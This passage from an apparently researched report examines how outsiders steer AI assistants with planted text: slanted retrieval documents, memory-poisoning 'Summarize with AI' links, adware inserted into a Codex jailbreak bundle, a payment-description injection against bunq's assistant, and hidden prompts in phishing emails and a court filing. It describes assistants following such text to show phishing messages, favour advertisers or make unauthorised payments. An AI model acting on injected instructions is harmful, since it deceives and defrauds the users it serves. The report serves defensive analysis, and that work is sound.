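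A slanted document in a company's retrieval system could have more influence than in the experiments, because the company may have very little else on the subject. Yang and colleagues tested planted documents at up to 19% of the material on a topic. If a hospital has three documents about a pump and the manufacturer supplies four more, the manufacturer has written 57% of the hospital's material on that pump. None of these studies measured the effect of a share that large, but the slant grew with every increase they tested.

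Other differences make a company's internal assistant harder to slant. Many of the questions it gets have one correct answer, such as how many days of leave a nurse gets, and an attacker who uses only true statements can do little to slant that answer. About 87% of Wu and Saxena's planted passages were both highly relevant and clearly slanted on disputed questions, compared with 72 to 76% on questions from a dataset with a narrower, more factual focus. The Topic-FlipRAG attacker also needs to question the system and see its sources, which an outsider normally can't do with an internal assistant. The exposed questions are therefore mainly about choosing between suppliers, treatments or investments when an interested party has written most of the files on them.

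### Tracing an answer back to a passage

If an answer looks wrong, the company will want to know which document caused it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes methods that trace an answer to a segment of the model's input, to a document or to a whole dataset. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer to individual characters, because a few manipulative words may sit in a long, otherwise harmless passage.

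*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. The program sorts the stored passages by similarity to the question and divides them into blocks of the size the model normally reads. It repeats the question with each block in turn, stopping once enough blocks no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each passage in the tested blocks on how well it matches the question and how strongly it pushes the model towards the error, and separates the suspicious passages from the rest. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models. But it depends on somebody noticing an error, so it doesn't help when the slanted passages are true, as when a buyer reads three true statements in favour of a pump.

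*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes TRACE, a program that checks retrieved passages for signs of an attack before the model answers. It finds the words in each passage that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alert if the same words recur across several passages. This requires access to the model's parameters, so TRACE can't be used with most commercial models. At a balanced setting, it detected 88% of attacks that planted false answers to factual questions, with false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 100 were under attack, 10,000 questions would produce 88 correct alerts and about 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only for a first screening.

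TRACE's false alarm rate rose to 39% in a small test where several genuine passages supported the same correct answer. The method detects agreement between passages but can't show whether that agreement is honest. The same problem arises when thousands of accounts recommend the same boiler. The team also didn't test TRACE on slanted answers, where each passage may make a different argument and no particular word needs to recur. For those answers, a record of which passages the model read and who supplied them may be more useful. A hospital could then see that two of the three passages behind its pump recommendation came from the manufacturer.

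## Companies writing themselves into assistants' memory

Some companies try to influence an assistant through the notes it keeps about its user. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were publishing "Summarize with AI" buttons that also sent the assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Most readers would never notice the request. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

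### From one click to a later answer

The button is a link that opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a message already filled in. The message contains the summary request described on the button's label, followed by the request about the company. If the assistant complies, it saves a note. The reader gets the summary and probably forgets the page. When the reader asks a new question weeks later, the software adds the saved note to the model's input, and the model treats the note as one of the reader's own preferences.

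The outsider's text reaches the model as part of the user's message, as in the browser attack that Lee and colleagues simulated. Users are entitled to tell their assistant what to remember, so a model that follows the text is correctly giving priority to the user's message. Training it not to follow instructions in documents would not help with the cases in Microsoft's report, because they all used links to put the text in that message.

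### Fifty prompts in 60 days

Microsoft researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, gives "over 50 companies", which is apparently the number of prompts misreported as the number of companies.

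All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of sales copy for the assistant to store in its memory. Microsoft also worries that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers post there, though it reports no test of this.

The companies didn't need much technical skill, because marketers were giving the tools away. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, June 2025) described the method as "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank highly in search results. Yesilyurt offered a free link generator and website plug-in. He suggested that retailers promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that shoppers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the shoppers asked what to buy. He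 wrote that nobody was using the buttons yet. Microsoft published its count about eight months later.

### Attempts and effects

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note, or whether any later recommendation changed. It also didn't give the total number of links it reviewed, so its figures can't show how common the practice is. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot.

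Marketers have little evidence of an effect either. A Search Engine Journal writer tested a ChatGPT account that had no saved note about a site using the buttons, and ChatGPT did not cite the site. This suggests that any effect is limited to people who click, but it doesn't show that clicking works. Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, writes in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* that there is no evidence the buttons improve a site's search ranking or its citations in AI answers at scale. Visits from ChatGPT to one well-known food site that added the buttons rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, but the site had also added written summaries to its pages, and more people were using ChatGPT to find things.

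Better evidence comes from a laboratory study. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false notes about users through documents that an assistant read, then tested the assistant in new conversations without those documents. They measured three steps separately, because a planted note has to pass all of them:

chance of a changed answer = chance of saving the note × chance of retrieving it × chance of using it

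The table gives the results for notes about a user's preferences and beliefs, the kind a marketer would want. "Related" means the later conversation was on the same subject as the note.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved, related | Used once retrieved, related | Used once retrieved, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 2% |
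| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 6% |

For GPT-5.5, the chance of a changed answer in a related conversation is about 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or 50%. The team's combined figures range from 41 to 74% in related conversations and from 0 to 1% in unrelated ones. A planted note can therefore affect a conversation that doesn't involve the original page, but it seldom affects one on a different subject. This hardly limits an advertiser, since a cloud supplier only wants the note to affect answers about cloud suppliers.

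The rates for saving notes are probably close to the worst case for text in a document, because the researchers used a program to refine the wording. When they put the request in a fake user review instead, GPT-5.5 saved the note only 4.2% of the time and Claude never did, though DeepSeek did 79% of the time. The companies' requests are also crude, but they arrive as the user's own message, so neither set of rates applies directly to them. The researchers also repeated 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. All 25 had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result confirms that the attacks work on real products but is weak evidence of how often.

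A long-standing user may be somewhat safer. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, includes a test in which the memory already contains ordinary conversations. The attacks were weaker in every memory system tested, because the planted notes had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. With one system, Memora, the attacks still succeeded at least once in 45% of the test sequences. In three other systems, the planted notes also made the assistant worse at recalling the genuine conversations.

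### The marketers' defence

Markee agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but argues in Search Engine Land that most AI buttons are closer to bookmarks. He says the user can see, edit or ignore the message, and that any saved note affects only that user's assistant. His example of good practice is a recipe site that uses the message to ask the assistant to write a summary and to associate the site with expertise in its subject.

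Microsoft, however, says the links run automatically when someone clicks. Assistants may differ on this. If the message runs at once, the user has no chance to edit it. Even if the assistant waits for the user to send it, someone who has just clicked a button marked "summarise" has little reason to read the whole message. A fairer test of consent is whether the button's label mentions the memory. "Remember this site" passes, but the recipe site's button fails if it offers only a summary.

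Markee's figures do show that readers find the buttons useful. On the food site, they clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 1,640 times to scale a recipe, but only 745 times for a summary. All three functions would work just as well without a request to remember the site.

His point that a note affects only one user is less reassuring at work, where one employee's decision can commit the whole company.

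### How a planted note could affect a purchase

Microsoft illustrates the danger with a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a summary button on a blog post and, weeks later, asks an AI assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictitious supplier, and the company signs a multi-year contract worth millions. Microsoft reports no real purchase of this kind, but the story can help a company work out which of its normal controls would catch the problem.

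Suppose eight suppliers could do the job and the finance chief asks the assistant for the best four. Without the note, Relecloud would come sixth. With it, Relecloud comes first and the supplier that should have been fourth drops off the list. Staff then collect four bids, call references, review security and negotiate the price. They might discover that Relecloud is a bad supplier, but if it is merely adequate it will probably pass, and none of these checks can show them that a better supplier never had the chance to bid.

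The bias could also get into the scoring criteria. If the assistant drafts the scoring sheet, it may give extra weight to a feature that Relecloud advertises, and a committee that scores every bid honestly will still favour Relecloud. An auditor who later opens the purchasing file will find a reasoned comparison, perhaps with accurate citations, but not the note that influenced it, which is in one employee's account settings.

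The finance chief's own scepticism may not help much. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. The summaries often influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful. A buyer who sincerely says the assistant's list was "only a starting point" may therefore be underestimating its influence.

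An easy check is to have a colleague ask the same question from another account, since the note is stored only in the first. This fails if the colleague clicked the same button, which is quite possible if the supplier emailed it to the whole department. An account with memory switched off is a better comparison. Either comparison requires asking the question several times, because answers vary even without a planted note.

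### Advertisements in a coding agent's instructions

Besides memory, an outsider can change an AI agent's standing instructions. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) gave a name to doing this for commercial ends. The security company had examined Haiou, a free bundle meant to get around the safety restrictions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Haiou also changes Codex's general instructions so that the agent's reply to an ordinary greeting includes an advertisement for a gateway, a service that passes requests between an application and a model provider.

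According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), the likely business model is to give the bundle away and earn money from customers of the gateway. OpenAI does not officially offer Codex in mainland China, so the likely customers are people there who want to use Western coding tools. Between July and early November 2026, the bundle received 403 stars and was copied 77 times on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work like bookmarks, so nobody knows how many people installed it. A separate tool for configuring Codex also includes the bundle, and that tool's users may not realise they have it.

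In *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, Drimel (2026) writes that Check Point's team did not see Haiou steal any company data and that the gateway is not known to be malicious. The developer had apparently also experimented with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and refused to follow it.

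An advertisement in reply to "hello" is easy to notice. Drimel is more concerned that the same method could quietly bias technical advice, although Check Point reports no case of this. For example, a coding agent told to prefer one company's paid database might build it into a product before anyone compared the alternatives. Ordinary security software might miss the change because it consists of plain sentences in a settings file, not a malicious program.

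### Finding and deleting planted notes

Users can read and delete what their assistant has saved. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the list is under "Saved memories" in the chat's personalisation settings, where users can remove single entries or turn the feature off. ChatGPT has a similar list under "Personalization", which Yesilyurt pointed out to fellow marketers in 2025. An entry is suspect if the user doesn't remember creating it, especially if it praises a company or calls a website an authority. Microsoft also suggests clearing the whole memory from time to time, but this removes the user's real preferences too.

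Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommends a product and requesting references, but this is a weaker check. Laddha and colleagues found that models hardly ever mention a conflict between their instructions. A model can also find good references for a supplier that it put first because of a planted note.

Administrators can search their organisation's email, chat messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled message about remembering or trusting a source. Microsoft supplies ready-made searches for Defender, a security product it sells, so it gains if customers worry about this problem. Administrators can also search other records, such as web traffic logs, which could include links that employees opened by clicking buttons on ordinary websites.

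The ready-made searches cover a week and can reach back at most 30 days, half the period Microsoft studied, so they could miss a click from six weeks before a purchase. A match shows that a link arrived or that someone clicked it. Finding out whether the assistant saved anything requires checking that employee's memory. Some matches will be harmless, because people have honest reasons to ask an assistant to remember or cite something.

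For a coding agent, an administrator can compare the file of standing instructions with an approved copy. In both cases, deleting the planted text protects only future conversations. It doesn't change a shortlist or scoring sheet that the assistant has already drafted, and staff would need to know when the text was added to decide which work to recheck.

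## A bank assistant steered by a two-cent transfer

In April 2026 the security firm Blue41 reported that the text attached to a €0.02 transfer could make a bank's AI assistant show the customer a phishing message, one that imitates a trusted organisation to get passwords or money. Unlike a button that writes to an assistant's memory, a transfer needs no click from the customer, because banks normally credit small payments without asking the recipient.

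### The test on bunq's assistant

The bank was bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Blue41 found the weakness in an authorised test while helping bunq secure its assistant. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test for Blue41 in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*.

The attacker sends a bank customer €0.02 and writes an instruction in the description field, where most people would put something like "dinner on Friday". Later the customer opens the bank's app and asks the assistant to show recent transactions. Software fetches the records and passes them to the language model, which follows the attacker's instruction. The customer then sees what looks like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. The attacker never gains access to the customer's phone or the bank's computers. Blue41 made this attack work on a real bank's assistant.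 It is nearly the same as the NCSC's banking example, mentioned earlier.

The customer has good reason to believe the message because it appears in the bank's own app, replies to a question they asked, and can mention real payments from their account. The usual advice about phishing is to check the sender, but here the sender really is the bank's assistant. In *Prompt Injection*, an article for the Association of German Banks, Dang warns customers that criminals hide instructions for AI systems in websites and documents, but a customer who remembered that warning might still not suspect their own list of payments.

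bunq had itself promoted this trust five weeks earlier. bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) reports that 66% of users trust AI tools from their bank more than general chatbots. (The title overstates this, since the figure counts people and doesn't measure how much they trust anything.) The bank also says that its assistant, Finn, fully resolves 84% of queries without human help. An employee would therefore be unlikely to see a false message before the customer acted on it.

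bunq's assistant already had filters against injected instructions. They caught a crude attempt with high confidence, but a description that resembled ordinary payment text got through. Blue41 and bunq then discussed giving the model fewer fields that outsiders write, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links to outside websites, and monitoring the assistant for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme say the two companies confirmed together that bunq's changes solved the problem. They don't say which of these changes bunq made, or how many attacks they tried afterwards.

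### How far to trust the account

bunq does not appear to have commented publicly on the test, so the only description comes from the firm that carried it out. Blue41 sells software that monitors AI assistants, and it benefits if banks conclude that filters are not enough. It doesn't report how many times it tried the attack or how often the attack worked, whereas Lee and colleagues' experiment on medical advice gave counts for every scenario. The test therefore shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

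Blue41 has published its account both with and without the bank's name, which matters to anyone citing the case. In June 2026 readers noticed that the original version's web address had begun to redirect to the firm's home page. The other version is nearly identical but calls the bank only "a leading European bank". Its text gives the transfer as €0.02 and a caption gives €0.01, though the difference doesn't affect the attack.

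Those readers were commenting on *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (2026), a Hacker News discussion started by the user tvissers, apparently Vissers himself. One of them thought the attack was impractical because the customer must receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about it and then click a link. tvissers answered that the customer doesn't have to ask about that payment, since any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions could bring in the text. This is a good answer because, according to bunq, one of the most common questions is how much the customer spent on groceries this month, and the assistant can't work that out without looking at transactions.

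Another reader raised a stronger objection, that the bank can see who sent the money. Ten thousand transfers of €0.02 would cost only €200, but a bank could notice the pattern and trace it to an account. Criminals can partly get around this by using accounts in other people's names. But customers can't normally delete a payment as they can a phishing email, so the text stays in the account's history, and the assistant may read it again whenever a question covers that date.

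### A second bank

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more serious flaw at another, unnamed bank, where the security company has its own business account. That bank's assistant could read payment references and uploaded invoices, and the app ran some of the assistant's answers as web code instead of showing them as plain text. An outsider's text could therefore run as a program inside the customer's logged-in session, leaving the extra login check as the only barrier to emptying the account.

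The company demonstrated this with an invoice and with payment references. The payment demonstration is weaker evidence because the testers typed some of the instructions into the chat themselves, to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live banking system. It does not prove that text in the payments alone would have been enough.

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later, apparently by making the app show the assistant's answers as plain text. This stops an outsider's code from running, but it would not stop a false message in ordinary words, which is all the attack on bunq's assistant needed.

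The bank was wrong when it first classed the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves, because customers don't write everything in their own accounts.

### Records that outsiders write

People outside a company write much of the text in its records. Companies own the database and control who can open it, and they tend to think of the records as their own.

| Record | Who writes the text | Who might ask an assistant about it | What the writer might want the answer to be |
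|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | The payer | The account holder | "Log in again here" |
| Support ticket | The customer | Support staff | "This refund is due" |
| CV | The applicant | A recruiter | "Invite this person" |
| Invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as one | Accounts staff | "Pay this today" |
| Product file | The manufacturer | A hospital's buyer | "This pump is the best choice" |
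| Court filing | A party to the case | A clerk or the other side's lawyers | "This argument is sound" |

A bank transfer record combines a date and amount supplied by the bank's systems with a description written by the payer. The bank checks that the payer has the money, but it has had little reason to check whether the description reads like an order, because an odd description was harmless when software only stored and displayed it. Vissers and Van hamme say that merchants' details and notes about customers can also carry such text.

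Ordinary office work can also hide where a text came from. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a note, the note appears under the employee's name. A rule that the assistant should trust notes written by staff would then also apply to the customer's text.

Outsiders can often guess what an employee will ask the assistant, even though they can rarely choose the question. Almost everyone who gives an assistant a CV wants to know whether the applicant is any good, and almost everyone who gives it an invoice wants to know what to pay and when. An attacker can write for that question without ever seeing the company's system. In the retrieval experiments described earlier, an attacker usually had to get a document ranked above its competitors first. That step isn't needed when an employee asks the assistant about a particular invoice.

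### Phishing emails with a second reader

Criminals have begun to try this by email. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with one message for the recipient and another for the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the visible part offered a password-protected attachment, which security software can't easily inspect. The hidden part could make the assistant present the email as genuine or urgent when summarising the inbox. The email came from a public-sector address and looked like internal correspondence, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation.

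The hidden text gives the attacker another chance, because someone who ignored the email may still find it at the top of the assistant's to-do list. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, quotes the software developer Apollo Raines as saying that people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistant.

Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details, and a CV with a hidden request for a score of 10 out of 10. Barracuda also warns that text planted this way can make an assistant leak data.

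Neither Mascellino nor Arntz reports that any assistant obeyed these instructions or that anyone lost money, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz notes that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool extracts the text of an email before passing it on. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described harmful prompts inside innocent-looking emails.

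Two weeks later, on 22 October, the email security company Sublime Security observed a similar campaign that used fake invoices for about US$88,000 (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The senders posed as the target company's chief executive or co-founder, wrote mainly to financial controllers, and mentioned a 10% discount that was about to expire. Invisible text told any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with its invoice, to what looked like the company's own accounts payable address. If an agent did so, the accounts staff would receive the invoice from their own financial controller, as if the controller had already seen it.

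Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the trick and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email or that any company paid. He also does not say how many models Sublime tested or whether they could forward email, so the test cannot show that an agent able to do so would be safe.

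These campaigns may also be atypical of injected text in email. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote for Sublime in June that almost all the cases they had seen tried to make AI security tools classify a harmful email as safe. The victim is still the person who opens the email, but the planted text changes how a filter classifies the email rather than an answer that somebody reads.

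Security companies can also count attempts more easily than successes. They find the emails by scanning for hidden text, but only the summary on someone's screen shows whether the assistant followed it, and the reader has no reason to report a summary that seems normal.

### Hidden text in a court filing

Matthew Elliott was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion containing tiny white text on a white background, which instructed any AI model reading the document to agree with him. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) describes this as apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court.

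The hidden prompt injection failed. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court noticed unusual white space in the document, and that the judge, Walter Spader, said the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. The court therefore had no assistant for the text to influence. The opposing lawyers also received the filing, but no one has reported whether they used AI to read it.

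404 Media asked ChatGPT to decide the motion. Its decision went against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. 404 Media ran the test only once, with no control, and a weak motion might have lost anyway. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, lawyers who had tried the technique earlier found that some models detected it quickly and others did not.

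Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its systems to find out whether anyone read his filings. He could have tested for an AI reader equally well by asking for some harmless sign, without instructing it to take his side. He kept hiding text after the court caught him, including a greeting and a link to a video, and said that these were jokes. In a decision that JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* dates to 6 August, Spader withdrew his right to file electronically and required him to bring paper copies to the clerk's office. White text disappears when printed on white paper. Elliott objected that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning. He may be right, but a clerk would also be more likely to see it.

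Spader was not against AI, and Techdirt quotes his statement that he used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision for this case. That decision came from another court, but a judge who used a model to translate a party's foreign-language exhibits would be giving it text written by someone with a stake in the answer.

The Brazilian decision concerned two lawyers who had hidden similar white text in a petition to a labour court. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the court discovered the text and fined them, and Ward adds that this happened before the text could affect the outcome. Both describe the court's own AI as the target. According to Ward, the text gave an instruction to contest the petition "only superficially" and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. But contesting a petition is normally the job of the other side's lawyers, so the text may have been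 meant for an assistant drafting their defence.

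## What the cases share, and why enterprises are exposed

The six main cases described so far range from poisoned training data to a two-cent bank transfer. The table compares them.

| Case | Entry point | Access needed | Who did it | How long the effect lasts | Measurement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False vaccine articles | Training data | A way to get text into a training set | Researchers | As long as the model is in use | Harmful content rose by 4.8%, probably percentage points, when 0.001% of the training text was false | Possible |
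| Injected medical advice | The patient's message | Control of the patient's browser or of connecting software | Researchers | One conversation | Unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, and in 4 of 108 without the attack | Possible |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Web pages | A subscription to a publishing tool | A broadcaster and a man in the trade | Until searches stop finding the pages | Two chatbots recommended it; no success rate | False recommendations reached the public, but nobody could buy the product |
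| Slanted documents | Files that the assistant searches | A way to get a file into the collection | Researchers | Until someone removes the file | Stance of the answers, and opinions of student volunteers | Changed opinions in experiments; otherwise possible |
| Notes in an assistant's memory | A link that fills in the user's message | One click by the user | 31 companies | Until someone deletes the note | About 50 prompts in 60 days | Possible |
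| Bank assistant | Payment description | €0.02 and the customer's account number | A security company, with the bank's permission | While the payment stays in the history, unless the bank fixes the flaw | One successful demonstration; no success rate | Possible |

The wristband case is the only one of the six in which false answers are known to have reached the public. The Star reports that a chatbot recommended the wristband to ordinary users, as well as to the reporters, in the week of the broadcast.

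The durations for web pages and files are minimums. Chen and Zhu, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, point out in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that reposts and cached copies can keep a false claim in circulation after its author has deleted the original.

### Text from outside

None of these attacks requires breaking into the deployer's computers. The attack on medical advice comes closest because it needs tampered software, but that software could be a browser extension on the patient's laptop. Most of the others rely on things strangers are normally free to do, such as publishing an article, sending a product sheet or making a payment.

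In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, compares this kind of manipulation to stocking a reference room for the model in advance. If many well-formatted documents in the room repeat a claim, the model may present it as the consensus.

The number of organisations that use language models is therefore a poor guide to how many are exposed. Outsiders have little opportunity to steer a model that a firm's staff use only to shorten their own memos. But if a bank's assistant reads payment descriptions, anyone who can pay a customer has an opportunity to steer it. Goh and colleagues list triage tools for emergency departments and software that drafts clinical notes among the uses in healthcare. Both may read text that patients or other institutions wrote.

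Some of the evidence on adoption comes from companies that sell related services. Blue41's *Securing a European Bank's Financial AI Assistant* says that financial institutions now use assistants to serve both customers and staff, but gives no figures. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that traditional search traffic will fall by 25% in 2026. Because the forecast concerns the public's habits, it is more relevant to the danger to brands than to companies' internal assistants. An organisation can measure its own exposure more directly by counting how many of its assistant's answers draw on text from outside.

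### What a deployer can inspect

Few hospitals could train a language model from scratch. Goh and colleagues explain that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run an open model on their own machines. This keeps patient data inside the hospital and gives its staff a copy of the model's parameters, but the staff can't tell from the parameters what the model learned or from whom. Even if a hospital obtained the training data, having experts read it all would cost too much.

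However, this explains only the case of the false vaccine articles. In the other five, the planted text is in a message, web page, file, saved note or payment, where someone can read it. A bank, for example, can read its customers' payment descriptions even if it can't see its supplier's training data. Most of these attacks are hard for the deployer to catch because it has far too much text to read and no reason to suspect a particular line.

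Enterprises usually test the finished assistant in place of inspection, but they learn little unless the test resembles the attack. bunq's filters caught a crude injected instruction and missed one that looked like an ordinary payment. A survey of whether banks screen for injected text could have counted bunq as protected shortly before Blue41 got through. It would be more useful to ask who wrote the test attacks and whether the testers used the same records that the assistant reads in deployment.

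### How far one source can spread

Poisoned training data can affect every customer of the model's provider, and a planted web page can affect anyone whose question leads the chatbot to it. A bank transfer reaches only its recipient, and a saved note normally affects only one user.

A planted document can also influence answers to questions its author never considered. In their 2026 study of opinion manipulation, Gong and colleagues planted ten documents for each topic and asked an average of 146 related questions per topic. With the most easily influenced retriever, at least one planted document reached the model for about 65 of the questions, and about 40 answers moved in the planted direction. At least five of those would probably have moved anyway through ordinary variation. With a stronger retriever, about 18 answers moved, again including at least five that were probably due to ordinary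 variation.

In a company, many employees may ask each of those questions. If a supplier's documents slant the answers to 13 questions and 20 people ask each one, the company gets 260 slanted answers. Employees may also reassure each other, since colleagues who ask the same assistant will get the same slanted answer.

### Why employees may not notice

Lee and colleagues conclude from their medical experiment that injected recommendations are hard to distinguish from a model's normal behaviour. Blue41 argues that a manipulated assistant often changes in ways that monitoring can detect, for example by adding links to outside websites or leaving out information it would normally show.

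Both can be right, depending on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants a bank customer's password usually has to send the customer somewhere to type it, and an unexpected link is easy to spot. A manufacturer that wants a hospital to buy its pump needs only a favourable comparison, and the hospital has already asked for a comparison. Blue41 also sells this kind of monitoring.

In both of Gong and colleagues' experiments with students, slanted answers appeared to influence opinions after only three or four rounds of questions on each topic.

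These were students giving opinions on public questions, with nothing at stake if they were wrong. Buyers and doctors know more about their subjects and have more at stake, so they may be harder to influence. But most people already have a view of Joe Biden, whereas a buyer comparing infusion pumps may have no opinion until the assistant supplies one. Buyers also see only one version of the answer. The *First Impressions* experiment, described earlier, suggests that they might underestimate the answer's influence on them even when asked about it.

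### Rivals and marketers

Researchers, a broadcaster and a security company staged five of the six cases. The 31 companies in Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) are the only outsiders in the table who acted for their own gain. Several of their prompts promoted sites that offer health advice or financial services. One promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's.

In Beijing Youth Daily, Wang Dingtao, who runs a digital communication committee at an industry association, says that many clients for generative engine optimisation (GEO) in China are small or new brands. They can't afford to advertise on the large platforms, and chatbots rarely mention them unprompted. Sellers of health products, physiotherapy devices, functional appliances and cosmetics are also keen to buy GEO, because their profit margins are high and their industries' standards are less developed.

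Some of these clients have a reasonable complaint. A small company with a good blood pressure monitor loses sales if chatbots recommend only famous brands, and publishing accurate information about the monitor helps buyers too. But high margins and loose standards also attract sellers of products that don't work.

Three months after the Apollo-9 broadcast, Beijing Youth Daily found that GEO was still being sold and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Sellers who had once offered to influence models' answers now more often promised to improve how accurately models understand a brand.

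A company that won't pay for GEO can lose its place in chatbots' answers to a rival that does. Web search created similar pressures. Cheng recalls that Baidu and other Chinese search companies faced scrutiny over paid rankings that blurred the line between advertisements and results. Search companies could label paid results, but a chatbot that repeats planted reviews may have no information showing that someone paid for them, so it can't label them.

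### Losses by sector

**Healthcare.** The worst outcome would be an injury to a patient, followed by a claim against the hospital. None of the medical experiments involved real patients, so there is no documented case of either. If an injury did occur, the hospital might not recognise its cause. Goh and colleagues warn that a model altered before the hospital acquired it would cause incidents later, with no obvious trace of the tampering. Staff would probably record these incidents as ordinary model errors or clinicians' mistakes.

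Slanted documents could also affect which treatments a hospital prefers. In Gong and colleagues' 2025 study, planted documents shifted answers about health and the environment by about 0.3 points on the two-point scale when they argued against something and 0.2 when they argued in favour, after subtracting ordinary variation. The average for all subjects was 0.25, so answers about health and the environment shifted about as much as answers on other subjects. The researchers asked about public controversies, though, and did not test decisions about individual patients.

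**Finance.** The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) is the most direct report of lost money. It describes two active campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led AI agents to make unauthorised payments or trust fake sites. The entry reports financial losses but names no victim and gives no amount. It is also AI-generated and relies on findings from a company that sells security products. It is therefore evidence that criminals are attempting this fraud, but not of how much the fraud costs.

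Blue41 notes that the risk grows as an assistant is allowed to do more. An assistant that only reads payments can mislead a customer, who still has to act on the false message. One that can also send money could complete the fraud without the customer. Blue41's test deceived no real customer, and the fake invoices for US$88,000 described earlier led to no reported payment.

Harm from bad advice is harder to document than a stolen payment. Caixin Global describes the sale of services that shape what chatbots tell investors, but does not report a loss by any particular investor. Microsoft warns of a small business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a manipulated assistant's advice, but the example is hypothetical.

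**Purchasing.** Beijing Youth Daily mentions fake reviews that influenced a decision to buy a coffee machine. This is better evidence of a changed purchase than the Apollo-9 demonstration, but a coffee machine is a much smaller purchase than a company's contract worth millions. Microsoft's example of such a contract, with the cloud supplier Relecloud, is fictional.

The loss from a slanted purchase is usually much smaller than the value of the contract, because the buyer still receives something. Suppose a company pays €5 million for a service that a better supplier would have provided for €4.6 million. It has lost €400,000, plus the cost of switching if it later changes supplier. The better supplier has lost the whole sale and is even less likely than the buyer to discover why.

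**Brands.** Answers from assistants that a company doesn't run can still harm it. This risk is the best documented of the four, since researchers have found assistants presenting scammers' phone numbers as those of real companies, as in the Emirates case. The company can't correct the assistant, and customers who lose money may blame the brand.

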